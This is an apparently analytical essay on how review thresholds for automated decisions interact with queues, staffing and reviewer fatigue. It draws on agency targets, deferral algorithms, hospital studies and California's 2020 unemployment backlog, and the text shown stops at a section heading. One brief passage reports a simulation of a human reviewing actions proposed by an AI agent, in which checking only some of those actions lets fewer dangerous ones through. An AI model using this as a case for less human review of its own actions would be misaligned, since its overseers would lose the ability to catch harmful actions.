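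An average can also combine queues that move at very different speeds. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, lets people ask for an administrative review if they think a caseworker wrongly refused their immigration application. Staff make both the original decisions and the reviews, but the queue works like one behind an automated system. The ministry promised a result in 28 days and mostly met that standard until 2019. According to *An inspection of Administrative Reviews* (2026), by the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, it effectively abandoned the standard from 2021, and the government website now warns of waits of 12 months or more. EIN, an immigration law information service, reports the inspector's averages by type of case: 836 days for the scheme for EU citizens, 207 for applications from abroad and 185 for those made within the UK. Border Force reviews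 of cancelled visas still typically took less than 28 days.

The order in which reviewers take cases can change a service level without changing the average wait. In the hundred-day example, if reviewers always take the oldest case first, they finish only 17% of the 72,000 cases within two days. If from day 30 they instead review each day's new cases first and spend the remaining time on old ones, 65% meet the two-day limit. The backlog is the same size each day either way, so by the reasoning behind Little's law the average wait is still 5.8 days. But some people who joined the queue during the surge now wait 70 days, whereas nobody waits more than 12 when the oldest cases go first. Finishing a case that has already missed its deadline doesn't help the team meet the target, so the team has a reason to leave it until last.

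Makhijani and colleagues faced a related conflict at Facebook, where some reports need very quick review and every job has a deadline. They ranked jobs by the estimated probability of escalation plus a term that grew with time in the queue. Giving more weight to time in the queue reduced missed deadlines, but escalated jobs took longer.

A team can also improve its figures by taking easy cases first. In six hours a reviewer can finish 36 ten-minute cases or six one-hour cases, and most targets count them equally. The Home Office's target for asylum claims covered only those it considered "straightforward". ICIBI found that the Home Office decided all new straightforward claims within six months in 2014–15. It also dealt quickly with the others once it had removed whatever was delaying them, but ICIBI still asked it, in *An inspection of asylum casework, March to July 2015*, to look for ways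 to reduce the number of non-straightforward claims more than a year old.

In autumn 2016 the Home Office moved asylum staff to deal with children from the cleared camps in Calais. ICIBI's *An Inspection of Asylum intake and casework* found that the number of people waiting for a first decision rose that year. The proportion of claims classed as non-straightforward also rose, and the six-month standard didn't apply to those claims. The claims may have become harder, or staff may have used the label more freely. Either way, the standard covered a smaller proportion of the people waiting.

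The Home Office dropped the target in January 2019, a change that its staff and outside groups welcomed. ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework August 2020 to May 2021* reports that waits had lengthened every year since 2011, including the year when every new straightforward claim met the target. People who got a decision in 2020 had waited 449 days on average. Removing the target didn't shorten the queue either. More than 139,000 people were waiting by February 2023, according to ICIBI's *An inspection of asylum casework June to October 2023*.

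An organisation that selects its own cases for review can meet a target more easily by sending fewer of them to reviewers. The agency could keep its two-day promise by raising the review threshold until the software flagged only 700 cases a day. Another 1,300 cases a day would still be worth reviewing, but they would not count as late, because the promise covers only cases the software sends to a person.

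## How should the threshold move as the queue grows?

Raising the threshold when the queue gets long can be the best use of the reviewers' time, though it can also be a trick for meeting a target. Every case that joins a queue delays the ones behind it, and a review that comes too late may do no good, but a fixed threshold doesn't account for either problem.

Adjusting the threshold as the queue grows matters when staffing is uneven, as in a simulation by Lykouris and Weng. About 20 posts of one type and 40 of another arrive every hundred periods. For 4,000 periods, nine reviewers can together finish 45 posts per hundred periods. For the next 1,000, only two reviewers are available and can finish 10, and then the cycle repeats.

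If a fixed threshold sends only the first type to reviewers, the nine reviewers are idle more than half the time, yet about 100 posts pile up when only two are on duty. If it sends only the second type, the nine are busy nearly all the time, but 300 posts pile up during the short shift and the next long one clears only 200. The backlog would grow by 100 posts per cycle and reach about 10,000 by the end of the simulation. Sending both types would overload even the nine.

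### Letting the queue set the price

Lykouris and Weng propose a rule called Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay, or BACID. When a post arrives, the software first keeps or removes it, depending on whether posts of its type do more harm than good on average. That decision stands unless a reviewer overturns it. The software then estimates the loss if nobody reviews the post, which is the expected harm per period from a wrong decision, $r$, times the number of periods in which people will view the post, $\ell$. Next it counts the posts of the same type already waiting, $Q$, as a measure of the delay that one more would cause. It sends the post to reviewers if

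$$r\,\ell \;\ge\; \frac{Q}{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant that determines how much each waiting post counts.

The simulation has two types of post, usually harmless and borderline. If people view every post for 500 periods, the expected loss from not reviewing a post is about 42 for a usually harmless one and 175 for a borderline one. With the value of $\beta$ that Lykouris and Weng recommend, each waiting post raises the threshold for admitting another of its type by about 32. BACID therefore admits a borderline post if no more than five others of its type are waiting, and a usually harmless one if no more than one is, so the queue never exceeds eight posts. The rule adjusts to staffing without using the number of reviewers on duty as an input. When nine are on duty, they finish posts fast enough for BACID to admit about three-quarters of those that arrive, and when only two are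 on duty it admits about one in six.

The price plays the same role as $v$, the value of one more review, in the formula for a fixed number of reviews. Someone has to work out $v$ from forecasts of the cases and staff, but BACID sets the price from the queue.

Counting only waiting posts of the same type works when there are few types. If there were thousands, a new post would rarely have others of its type ahead of it, and BACID would admit too many posts to the review queue. Lykouris and Weng have a version for this case that counts all waiting posts that take about as long to review as the new one.

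Lykouris and Weng measure each rule by its *regret*, its extra loss per period compared with an ideal plan that has the same reviewers but knows the arrivals and staffing in advance. In the worst case, a fixed threshold's regret grows in proportion to the time posts stay in view, so if posts stay in view a hundred times as long, the regret can be a hundred times as large. The guaranteed upper limit on BACID's regret grows only with the square root of that time, so it would be ten times as large. They also prove that no rule that decides without randomness can improve on square-root growth in general.

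The BACID paper shows the weakness of fixed thresholds with a simple case. One post arrives every period, and a reviewer needs two periods on average to review it. Because all the posts are of the same type, a fixed threshold has to admit every post to review or none. If it admits none, the reviewer has no work. If it admits them all, the queue grows until posts wait for review longer than people keep viewing them. BACID admits posts until the queue reaches its limit, then admits them only about as fast as the reviewer finishes them.

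In the simulation with changing shifts, BACID's regret stayed close to zero whether posts were in view for 50 periods or 500, while the regret of the alternatives generally rose in proportion to the time in view. One alternative was given the arrival rates and staffing levels and used them to adjust the share of posts it admitted, but it did not account for the queue. It still did much worse than BACID, probably because it aimed for 100% utilisation, at which queues tend to keep growing.

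### The cost of joining the queue

Saketos and colleagues derive the optimal rule for a system in which a language model answers questions and an expert can correct the answers. At most one question arrives in each round. They penalize the system for every wrong answer it gives, every answer it sends to the expert, and every round a question spends in the queue.

The *marginal cost of deferral*, $M_t(b)$, is the cost of a review plus the expected increase in future costs from adding one more case to the queue, in round $t$ with $b$ cases already waiting. Saketos and colleagues prove a lemma that says the system should defer only when the expected cost of an error is higher than that. In the notation used for Chow's rule,

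$$pL > M_t(b), \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad p > \frac{M_t(b)}{L}.$$

The lemma holds because the only differences between the two choices are that accepting the software's answer risks an error, while deferring the case requires a review and lengthens the queue. The threshold depends on the backlog because a case that joins a long queue adds more waiting. It also depends on time because a case that joins near the end of the run delays fewer later cases.

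Here is a simplified case with no later arrivals. An error costs \$200, a review costs \$10 and each unfinished case costs \$1 per round. The reviewer has a 50% chance of finishing a review in each round, so a review takes two rounds on average. A case that joins behind $b$ others takes $2(b+1)$ rounds on average to finish, and the threshold is

$$\frac{10 + 2(b+1)}{200}.$$

| Cases already waiting | Average rounds to completion | Marginal cost of deferral | Threshold |
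|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | \$12 | 6% |
| 9 | 20 | \$30 | 15% |
| 24 | 50 | \$60 | 30% |
| 49 | 100 | \$110 | 55% |

(Saketos and colleagues start charging for waiting one round later, which lowers each threshold by half a percentage point.)

Each waiting case raises the threshold by one percentage point. If the agency fixed the threshold at 6%, it would send a case with a 7% chance of error to the back of a queue of 49, and spend \$110 to avoid an expected loss of \$14. If it fixed the threshold at 55%, it would let through unchecked a case with a 50% chance of error while the reviewer had nothing to do, and lose \$100 on average to save \$12. When more cases are on the way, the threshold should be even higher, because each case that joins the queue also delays later cases or takes their place.

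Under this rule, whether a claim gets reviewed can depend on how long the queue is. For example, a claim with a 20% chance of error gets a review if it arrives when five cases are waiting, but not when thirty are.

### Only reviewed cases teach the system anything

Both rules depend on how often the software is wrong, and in practice only reviews reveal that. Nobody finds out whether an unreviewed decision was right, a problem called *selective feedback*. The feedback is also delayed, because a case in the queue provides no information until someone reviews it. The threshold that controls the queue also controls how much the system learns.

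Lykouris and Weng show that this can fail badly, using a version of BACID that starts out not knowing which posts are harmful. When it has little data on a type of post, it assumes the largest loss from an unreviewed post that the data allow, so uncertain posts tend to enter the review queue. This is a standard way to make an algorithm explore. In their simulation, half of text posts and 95% of videos are harmful, but people view the text posts for ten times as long. By the time the first video arrives, the text queue is long, and reviewers always take the next post from the longer queue. They see none of the about 38,000 videos that arrive. With no data on videos, the algorithm estimates that they do no harm on average and leaves them all up.

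The algorithm makes the best choice for each post, because a text post that stays in view longer deserves the review more. But it doesn't account for how reviewing a video could improve later decisions about videos. Lykouris and Weng fix this by adding a second queue, which holds one post and which reviewers handle first. A post can enter this queue if the algorithm can't tell whether posts of its type are harmful on average. In the simulation, this version quickly identified videos as harmful. DWP's random sample of low-risk requests for advances provides similar information.

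Saketos and colleagues propose an algorithm, KL-PBD, that uses low estimates of the language model's accuracy instead of reserving places for uncertain cases. (The letters stand for Kullback–Leibler, a measure of the difference between probabilities, and "pessimistic Bellman deferral".) For each level of confidence, KL-PBD uses the completed reviews to find the lowest accuracy that is still plausible. It puts these estimates into the formula for the optimal rule and defers a question if the model's estimated accuracy on it is below the threshold for the current queue.

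If the model is right 70% of the time at some level of confidence, there is about a one-in-six chance that its first five reviewed answers will all be right. An algorithm that used the average would then treat the model as perfect at that level and stop sending such answers to the expert, so no later review could correct the estimate. In a run of 100,000 questions, KL-PBD's estimate of the model's accuracy is only 6% after five right answers out of five, and 76% after fifty out of fifty. It therefore keeps sending answers to the expert for much longer, but still sends fewer when the queue is long.

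Saketos and colleagues compare KL-PBD with the best policy for someone who knows the true accuracies and faces the same queue. KL-PBD's total extra loss grows only with the logarithm of the number of questions if those accuracies are well away from the thresholds, and roughly with the square root in the worst case. They also prove that no algorithm can do much better in general.

### Tests on maths and medicine

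Saketos and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K (school maths problems), NuminaMath (harder maths) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical questions). Two small Qwen language models answered each question 20 times, and the confidence score was the share of answers that agreed. The penalty was 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 for each round in the queue. Each round, one question arrived and a simulated expert, who always gave the right answer, had a 35% chance of finishing a review. The queue held at most eight questions.

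On the two maths datasets, the scores were informative, and a method that used them as they were did about as well as KL-PBD over 100,000 questions. On MedMCQA, the scores were only weakly related to accuracy. Even when all 20 answers agreed, the larger model was right only 79% of the time and the smaller one 68%. On that dataset, the method that used the scores as they were had 20 to 65 times the regret of KL-PBD+. KL-PBD+ is a less cautious version of KL-PBD, and it did best in all six combinations of dataset and model.

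Another test on MedMCQA varied the speed of the expert. When reviews took time, KL-PBD had much lower regret than a learning algorithm that ignored the queue. When every review finished before the next question arrived, there was no queue, so accounting for it brought no gain. An organisation that always reviews cases immediately therefore has no queue-related reason to change its threshold, which in the \$200 example would stay at 5%, as under Chow's rule.

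### Where the rules can fail

BACID and KL-PBD both assume that reviewers are always right, but real reviewers make mistakes and may make more under pressure. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, drop this assumption in their own model of a team that checks AI-written drafts. A longer check catches more errors, but each extra minute helps less than the last, and some errors may escape any check. They too find that a busy team should raise the threshold for checking a draft, and they add that it should spend less time on each draft it checks. They point out that this reduces scrutiny "precisely when it would matter the most".

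In their model, uncaught errors return to the same team as extra work, which limits how much a higher threshold can help. Suppose a review takes ten minutes and fixing an uncaught error takes two hours. Skipping the review of a case with a 50% chance of error saves ten minutes now but adds an hour later, on average. Skipping a review adds to the team's total workload whenever the chance of error is above about 8%. A benefit agency whose reviewers also handle appeals could therefore make its backlog worse by raising the threshold to 55%. The rule could still work if $L$ included the cost of that extra work to a busy team, but then $L$ would also rise with the queue.

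The costs are uncertain as well. In the example, the threshold with 49 cases waiting is 55% because each unfinished case costs \$1 per round. If it cost 10 cents, the threshold would be 10%. Someone has to choose this cost, and an organisation that wants to review fewer cases could justify almost any threshold by setting it high enough.

When a post arrives on social media, nobody knows how much harm it will do while it waits for review, because that depends on how many people will see it. BACID assumes that a post does the same harm in every period and that the platform knows how long it will stay in view. *Scheduling in Queueing Systems with Uncertain and Evolving Holding Costs* (Gocmen, Lykouris and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which these assumptions matter. A text post and a video arrive in every period, and reviewers have time for one post. The text post does 2 units of harm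 per period for five periods if nobody reviews it. The video does 3 units in the first period, then has an equal chance of doing no more harm or going viral and doing 6 units in each of the next four.

The video has the higher initial loss and the higher expected total loss (15 against 10), so common rules for ordering a queue put it first. Reviewers then never reach the text posts, and the loss is 10 per period. If reviewers instead leave each video for one period and review it only if it goes viral, they can spend the other half of their time on text posts, and the loss falls to 8. A rule that decides once, when a post arrives, can't take into account whether the post later goes viral. In simulations with real view counts from YouTube and made-up probabilities of violation, Gocmen and colleagues found that a method based on this idea could prevent as many harmful views as existing methods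 with 11% to 20% fewer reviewer hours.

The last assumption is that the model's accuracy at each confidence level stays the same. KL-PBD learns what that accuracy is, so the confidence scores don't have to match it. But if fraudsters change their methods, years of old reviews may make the software look more reliable than it now is. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) studies this kind of change and finds that the threshold may need to move in the opposite direction. When the software becomes less reliable, it can be right to lower the threshold, send more cases to people and let the queue grow for a while. But if enough cases arrive and reliability falls far enough, no threshold can maintain safety standards without the queue growing endlessly.

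When applications surge, the threshold may need to rise if the cases are similar to earlier ones, or fall if the software has become worse at judging them.

### Is a higher threshold a sign of negligence?

A threshold that rises with the queue can be optimal when reviewer capacity is limited, so it isn't in itself a sign of negligence. If an agency reviewed cases with a 20% chance of error in March but not in April, an auditor would need to know how long the queue was in each month and whether the threshold fell again when the queue cleared. These models would not justify keeping the threshold at 55% when the queue is empty.

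The threshold is optimal only for the organisation's current number of reviewers, which BACID and KL-PBD both take as given. With 49 cases waiting, the rule in the example lets through a case with a 50% chance of error, at an expected loss of \$100 that an available reviewer could have prevented for \$12. That may be unavoidable in a bad week, but if the queue is that long all year, the organisation should reconsider how many reviewers it employs.

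## Do reviewers judge differently when they are overloaded?

Rules such as BACID and KL-PBD assume that every review is correct and that reviewers don't change how they work when the queue grows. But a reviewer with a long queue can read faster. This increases $c$, the number of cases each reviewer finishes in a day, which raises the ceiling on the deferral rate, $R \times c / N$, without any hiring.

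Suppose the agency's twenty reviewers cut their time per case from ten minutes to seven and a half. They then finish 960 cases a day instead of 720, and the deferral rate rises from 7.2% to 9.6%. At the slower pace they were always right and prevented 233 errors a day. If they are still always right at the faster pace, they prevent 269, because they reach 240 more of the cases with a 15% chance of error. But they spend less time on every case, including the 500 riskiest. If they get 5% of all their cases wrong as a result, they make 48 mistakes a day, and the net number of errors they prevent falls to 221. Once they get more than 3.75% wrong, they prevent fewer errors on net than they did at the slower pace.

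Either way, the agency's records would look better, with more reviews and a shorter queue. If 706 cases arrived each day, utilisation would drop from 98% to 74%.

Faster reading can also hide a shortage of reviewer time. When the number of cases doubles, a fixed limit on reviews would normally halve the deferral rate. If the same staff instead keep up by spending half as long on each case, the quality of the reviews falls but the deferral rate doesn't change. An outsider might then conclude that risk alone sets the threshold.

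Some of the most detailed evidence on how workload affects people's decisions comes from hospitals, which record both how busy the staff were and what happened to each patient.

### Midwives

*Gatekeepers at Work* (Freeman, Savva and Scholtes, 2016) studied 16,355 births in the delivery unit of a large UK teaching hospital between 2008 and 2013. A midwife looked after each mother, delivered the baby if the birth was uncomplicated and called in a doctor if it wasn't. This made her a *gatekeeper*, someone who handles some cases herself and controls access to a specialist for the rest. The midwives earned a fixed salary, so they had no financial reason to prefer one treatment to another.

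Births are hard to predict, so the number of patients per midwife varied a lot. The study compares a low workload of 0.39 patients per midwife with a high one of 1.90 (two standard deviations below and above the average), after adjusting for clinical differences between patients.

Busy midwives rationed an optional service in simpler births and passed more of the complex ones to doctors. Among women whose labour started on its own, the estimated share who had an epidural fell from 32.0% at low workload to 22.8% at high workload. An epidural relieves pain, but a midwife has to stay with the patient for at least half an hour afterwards. Among women whose labour was induced, which tends to make a birth more complex, the epidural rate did not change significantly, but the share of these births led by a doctor rose from 37.1% to 42.3%.

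Across all births, Freeman and colleagues found no detectable effect of workload on the share that doctors led, because changes in two groups cancelled out. As workload increased, the share rose among induced births but fell among the others, from 39.6% to 35.8%. It fell because fewer of those women had an epidural, and women who have one are more likely to need a doctor's help. An agency that watched only its reviewers' overall referral rate could miss a similar shift.

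The evidence for extra referrals is weaker than the evidence for rationing. If workload had no effect on referrals of induced births, chance would still produce a result at least this large about 3% of the time. The comparison is also between extremes, with nearly five times as many patients per midwife at the high workload as at the low one. Still, the effect on referrals was about as large as that of some medical risk factors, such as the mother's diabetes.

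The decisions made at low workload may not have been the right ones. Freeman and colleagues suggest that patients may be overtreated through extra referrals when midwives are busy and through extra epidurals when they are not. A reviewer with time to spare might similarly ask a claimant for documents that don't affect the decision.

### Emergency admissions

Finding out whether decisions get worse requires counting the errors. Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2020) did this in *Gatekeeping, Fast and Slow*, using data on more than 300,000 adult visits to the emergency department of a large UK teaching hospital, where doctors decide whether to admit patients or send them home.

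Unnecessary admissions and wrongful discharges are both hard to observe. In *Gatekeeping under Congestion*, an earlier version of the study, Freeman, Robinson and Scholtes (2017) looked for patients who left hospital within 24 hours of admission without any treatment or procedure. Some of these patients did need to be there, so changes in their number are a better guide to unnecessary admissions than the number itself. They counted a discharge as wrongful if the patient came back within seven days and was then admitted.

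Freeman and colleagues estimate that going from low to high congestion would raise the rate of unnecessary admissions by 27.1% and lower the rate of wrongful discharges by 17.2%. At the hospital's average error rates, that is about 12 more unnecessary admissions and 1 fewer wrongful discharge per 1,000 visits. Doctors most wanted to avoid wrongful discharges, and one told the researchers that "No one has ever been sued for admitting a patient to the hospital." When busy, they made fewer of these errors but more errors in total.

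In the 2017 version, each standard deviation of extra congestion raised avoidable admissions by 7.7% and cut wrongful discharges by 3.3%. The fall in wrongful discharges is less certain because that estimate was significant only at the 10% level.

Doctors were also under pressure from a government target that 95% of patients leave the department within four hours. Towards the end of the study period, the hospital faced a fine of £200 for each late patient in any month when it missed the target. According to Freeman and colleagues, patients waited less than 50 minutes on average to see a doctor when the department was quietest and more than 95 minutes when it was busiest. The longer wait alone reduced the time doctors had left for each decision, from about 190 minutes before the four-hour limit to about 145.

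The hospital's only way to take more time over hard cases was to move patients to a small unit with its own staff, where the four-hour limit didn't apply and a senior doctor made the decision within about a day. About 10% of patients went there. Freeman and colleagues estimate that without the unit, unnecessary admissions would have risen from 4.34% of visits to 4.96%, and wrongful discharges from 0.71% to 0.92%. When they instead compared matched patients, the effect on wrongful discharges was no longer significant. If doctors had chosen the same number of patients at random, the unit would have reduced unnecessary admissions by about half as much.

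They also estimate that the unit prevented more errors than its staff would have in the main department, even though adding them there would have reduced crowding. So although a shared queue shortens waits, a separate, slower queue for uncertain cases can reduce errors if someone chooses those cases well.

### Busy gatekeepers and busy specialists

In intensive care, congestion has the opposite effect on admissions. Freeman and colleagues cite Kim and others, who found that emergency patients were less likely to get a bed when the unit was fuller, and KC and Terwiesch, who found that a fuller unit was more likely to discharge patients early. Patients who were not admitted or were discharged early were more likely to need readmission to intensive care later.

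A busy gatekeeper may pass more cases on, while a busy specialist accepts fewer, because the congestion occurs in different places. An emergency doctor with too many patients can relieve the pressure by sending some to a ward, but an intensive-care unit with too few beds can only accept fewer patients or move some out.

The maternity data show both effects in one hospital. Induced mothers were more likely to have a doctor-led birth when the midwives were busy, but about 10 percentage points less likely when another patient was in the operating theatre.

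Freeman and colleagues note that busy gatekeepers can amplify a surge by passing on a larger share of cases. Suppose reviewers get 500 cases a day and pass 10% of them, or 50, to a senior team. If 700 cases arrive one day and the reviewers pass on 12%, the senior team gets 84. The reviewers' workload has then grown by 40% and the senior team's by 68%. If the senior team responds by accepting fewer cases, some of those that most need an expert will go without one.

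Patent examiners decide alone, and the legal scholars Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman found that those who get less time per application grant more of them. This is probably because an examiner has to find grounds to refuse an application, which takes time. The examiners' shortage of time is constant, so their position may be closer to that of a review team that is short of staff all year than one facing a temporary surge.

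### From hospitals to automated decisions

Only some people who review automated decisions can pass difficult cases to someone else. A content moderator who can hand a difficult post to a colleague is a gatekeeper, and the hospital studies suggest she will do so more often when busy. A DWP employee who has to approve or decline an advance can't pass it on in the process DWP describes, so the hospital studies can't predict whether that employee would approve more or fewer requests under pressure.

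The effect of overload probably depends on which decision takes less work and which mistake brings more blame. Emergency doctors feared wrongful discharges, so they admitted more patients. If managers criticise reviewers for every fraud they miss but never hear about honest claimants who lost their money, overloaded reviewers may decline more. If each refusal needs a written explanation, they may approve more, as the patent examiners did.

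Reviewers of automated decisions may also be able to simply agree with the software, a shortcut that the doctors and midwives in these studies didn't have. A reviewer who always agrees makes the same errors as the software. In the formula for reviewers who make mistakes, $(p - q)L - k$, the reviewer's error rate $q$ then equals the software's error rate $p$, so the review costs \$10 and prevents no errors. DWP makes the shortcut harder to take by hiding the score and mixing in low-risk requests. The hospital studies don't measure how often people take the shortcut under load, because no software recommended a decision.

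Hospitals also find out about some of their mistakes when patients come back, while a platform may never find out that it wrongly left a post up. This could make doctors more careful under pressure than reviewers who get no such feedback.

Workload can change the decisions of trained professionals who have no financial stake in them, and this seems likely to be true of people who review automated decisions too. An organisation could check its own reviewers by having a second person review a random sample of their cases from busy and quiet days. The second reviewer would need plenty of time and should not know the first decision. If they disagree more often with the decisions from busy days, on cases of similar difficulty, the team is probably sacrificing accuracy to keep up.

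### Simulations of tired reviewers

Some researchers have started to build falling accuracy into the rules for deferral. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, from April 2026, presents a method called FALCON. A person and an image classifier share a session of 100 or 200 images, and FALCON decides who labels each one. It keeps count of how many the person has done. If $n$ is that number, the person's chance of being right is

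$$w(n) = \begin{cases} w_{\text{start}} + (w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{start}})\left(\dfrac{n}{n_1}\right)^2 & \text{if } n \le n_1, \\[2ex] w_{\text{floor}} + \dfrac{w_{\text{peak}} - w_{\text{floor}}}{1 + e^{s(n - n_2)}} & \text{if } n > n_1. \end{cases}$$

The person's accuracy rises over the first $n_1$ images and then falls, most quickly around image $n_2$, until it levels off at $w_{\text{floor}}$. The constant $s$ sets how steep the decline is. With one of the paper's example settings and a session of 200 images, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches nearly 100% after 10 images, and falls to 85% after 75 images and 72% after 100.

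Each image that goes to the person therefore reduces accuracy on later ones. FALCON learns to account for this by trial and error over many simulated sessions. A user chooses a range for the person's share of the work, such as 55% to 65%. During training, a penalty grows whenever the share falls outside that range, which pushes FALCON to send the person more or fewer images. The penalty for sending too many images works much like $v$, the extra charge that keeps the agency's reviews within its staff's hours.

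FALCON scored higher than four existing methods on all four of its datasets, which included everyday photographs and slides of colon tissue. The score is roughly the average accuracy over all possible ways of splitting the work between person and software. Its lead over the best alternative ranged from 0.9 to 3 percentage points. In a further test on the photographs, every method trained on the same fatigue pattern used to test it. FALCON's lead was 0.8 points when the person hardly tired, 3.8 points with normal fatigue and 5 points with rapid fatigue, in which the person's accuracy dropped from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps.

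All the reviewers in these tests were simulated, so the results show that FALCON performs well under the fatigue curves its designers chose, but not that real reviewers tire this way. One curve, however, came from a study of real radiologists, whose recall fell from 78% to 66% over 100 consecutive mammogram readings. FALCON again beat the other methods when a simulated reviewer of colon slides followed that decline.

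The simulation in FALCON also leaves out the hospital studies' finding that busy emergency doctors made more errors of one kind and fewer of another. Its tired reviewer picks a wrong label at random. Accuracy in FALCON depends on how many images the person has already done, not on how many are waiting, though a reviewer may be tired with an empty queue or newly arrived with hundreds of cases waiting. Every image also adds the same amount of fatigue, however hard it is, and the person never recovers during a session.

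If reviewers do become less accurate as they review more cases, sending every case to a person may not be the safest policy, even when the person can get through them all. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer who approves or rejects actions that an AI agent proposes, such as running a command or deploying code. This reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 reviews and then gets steadily worse. The share of dangerous actions that get through is lowest, at 42%, when the reviewer checks 64% of all actions. It is 57% when the reviewer checks every action.

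As Turan says, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, sending every action for review would stop all the dangerous ones. Whether it is safer for real people to review only some actions, and how many, depends on how quickly their accuracy falls, which the simulation can't measure.

If real reviewers do tire, an organisation can't calculate its reviewer capacity from staff speed alone. It also has to decide how accurate the last review of the day must be, which may mean limiting how many cases each person takes. The agency's reviewers can each finish 36 cases a day at ten minutes per case, but if their accuracy drops sharply after the thirtieth, the team's useful capacity may be closer to 600 cases a day than 720.

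## What happened to flagged unemployment claims when pandemic volume hit?

Unemployment insurance pays workers part of their lost wages while they look for another job. Each US state runs its own programme under federal rules. In 2020, claims rose much faster than any state could train staff to review them, so we can use that year to test whether the number of claims people check depends on reviewer hours or on risk. California's experience is unusually well documented because first a team appointed by the governor and then the state auditor examined its records.

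### How a state decides a claim

To qualify for unemployment benefits, claimants must have earned enough in a set period and lost work through no fault of their own, and they must be able to work, available for work and looking for it. Software can check earnings by matching records, but often can't determine why someone lost a job. If a claimant quit or was fired for misconduct, a trained employee, usually called an adjudicator, may have to interview them before deciding the claim.

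California's Employment Development Department (EDD) uses software that tries to file each online unemployment claim automatically and sends the claim to staff if it finds a problem, such as a name that doesn't exactly match EDD's records, according to the California State Auditor's *EDD’s Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021). Once payments start, claimants must certify every two weeks that they are still eligible, and a wage figure that doesn't match can send the claim back to staff. Because these triggers are fixed rules rather than scores with a single threshold to raise, EDD could send fewer claims to staff only by relaxing a rule or switching it off.

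The US Department of Labor's target is for states to make 87% of first payments on time. In California, that normally means within 14 days of the end of the claimant's first eligible week. For decisions on questions such as why a claimant lost a job, the target is 80% within 21 days.

California was missing the second target before the pandemic. It made 64.7% of those decisions on time in the quarter ending June 2019, and 17.1% a year later. The share of first payments sent within 14 days fell less, from about 75% in April to September 2019 to 61% in the same months of 2020. In that 2020 period, 80% went out within 21 days, but there were so many claims that more than 800,000 people waited longer.

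### Ten times the capacity

New claims in the United States rose from just over 200,000 a week in early March 2020 to about 6 million a week a month later. California received nearly 2.4 million in April, about 13 times as many as in April 2019. In a letter to the governor, EDD (2020) said it had entered the year staffed for an unemployment rate of 3.9%; the rate was 16.2% by April.

In July, Governor Gavin Newsom appointed a "strike team", led by cabinet member Yolanda Richardson and Jennifer Pahlka, founder of the civic technology group Code for America, to find out why so many people were waiting. Richardson and Pahlka (2020) reported in *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* that EDD received an average of 60,368 online claims a day in the week ending 22 August, and that 40% of them, or 24,147 a day, went to staff. Staff had never finished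 more than 2,400 such claims a day in 2019 or 2020. They could therefore keep up only if no more than about 4% of claims were sent to them, a tenth of the actual share.

An experienced employee could process 24 claims a day, so EDD would have needed about a thousand experienced employees working at full capacity to keep up. Instead, the backlog of undecided claims grew by at least 10,000 a day. Richardson and Pahlka calculated that EDD could cope if it automated 94% of claims. That would still have left staff with 3,622 claims a day, about 50% more than they had ever finished in a day.

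If EDD had matched the share of claims it flagged to the reviewer hours it had, it would have flagged far fewer. The strike team asked it to turn off rules that flagged trivial differences, such as a middle initial on the claim when the federal record had no middle name. EDD didn't do this in time for the surge at the end of August, so the claims those rules flagged joined the queue. It thought that such a high volume of claims suggested more fraud, and that this was the wrong time to relax its defences.

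### What the identity checks caught

Identity checks accounted for 78% of the claims that went to staff. Richardson and Pahlka looked at 183,167 identity cases from May, June and July 2020 and found that EDD had judged 804 of the claimants to be impostors. Their report gives this as ".04%", but it is 0.44%, or one in 228. Some of the 804 may have been genuine too, because an appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that came before it in the first half of the year. (People with a good case are more likely to appeal, so the error rate among all such decisions was probably lower.)

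Over the same three months, EDD sent 1,383,302 claims to staff, mostly to confirm claimants' identities. None of those claimants could get a decision within 21 days. Anyone who had stolen a Social Security number and entered the details correctly could pass the automated check. The frauds then in the news, such as claims in the names of prisoners, had mostly passed the check that way. The rules flagged people with untidy records, who weren't necessarily the most likely to be committing fraud.

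EDD (2021) gave a very different account of the checks in its reply to a second audit, saying that manual identity verification had stopped 1.6 million fraudulent claims in 2020 before EDD paid them. The two figures probably measure different things. Staff told the strike team that the tens of thousands of people who hadn't answered requests for documents were fraudsters. If EDD counted everyone who failed to complete the check, its total would be far higher than the number of people it had confirmed were impostors.

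A claimant's failure to reply is weak evidence of fraud when the agency isn't reading its mail. The strike team saw unopened mail in every office it visited, and legislators' staff said constituents had sent in the same documents several times. At the end of August, 7,695 tasks were waiting for someone to shorten or correct an address, mostly because the address was too long for the database. Letters to those addresses would have come back as undeliverable. So 804 is probably too low a count of impostors and 1.6 million too high, and no one can tell from EDD's records how much fraud the checks prevented.

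### The checks that EDD dropped

EDD treated other checks very differently. On 20 March 2020, the head of its parent agency followed EDD's recommendation and told it to pay people without first deciding whether they were able to work and available for work. EDD then went beyond this instruction and stopped most other eligibility decisions, including whether people who had quit their jobs had a good reason. The California State Auditor found that it did this to manage its workload.

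By early December, staff had yet to resolve about 12.7 million possible eligibility issues that the software had flagged, affecting up to 2.4 million people. EDD estimated that each issue would take 30 minutes, so resolving even half would take more than 3 million hours, though an EDD manager thought this overstated the work. The Department of Labor had never waived the requirement to decide these issues, and that month it told EDD to resume the decisions and go back over the ones it had skipped.

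This is strong evidence that reviewer hours can decide whether a check takes place. But EDD didn't use a risk ranking to choose which checks to drop. It dropped the check for whether claimants had quit or committed misconduct, which had disqualified about 164,000 claims in 2019, equal to roughly 8% of the claims filed that year. It kept identity checks that found impostors in less than half a percent of cases. The comparison isn't exact, because most people who lost work in spring 2020 had clearly not quit, and an impostor may take more money than an honest person who misunderstood the rules.

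Claimants bore some of the risk, because EDD can demand repayment from people who turn out to have been ineligible, even if they answered every question truthfully. EDD also told people to stop certifying their eligibility for eight weeks in spring 2020, then asked nearly 1.7 million of them to certify retroactively.

### More staff, fewer finished claims

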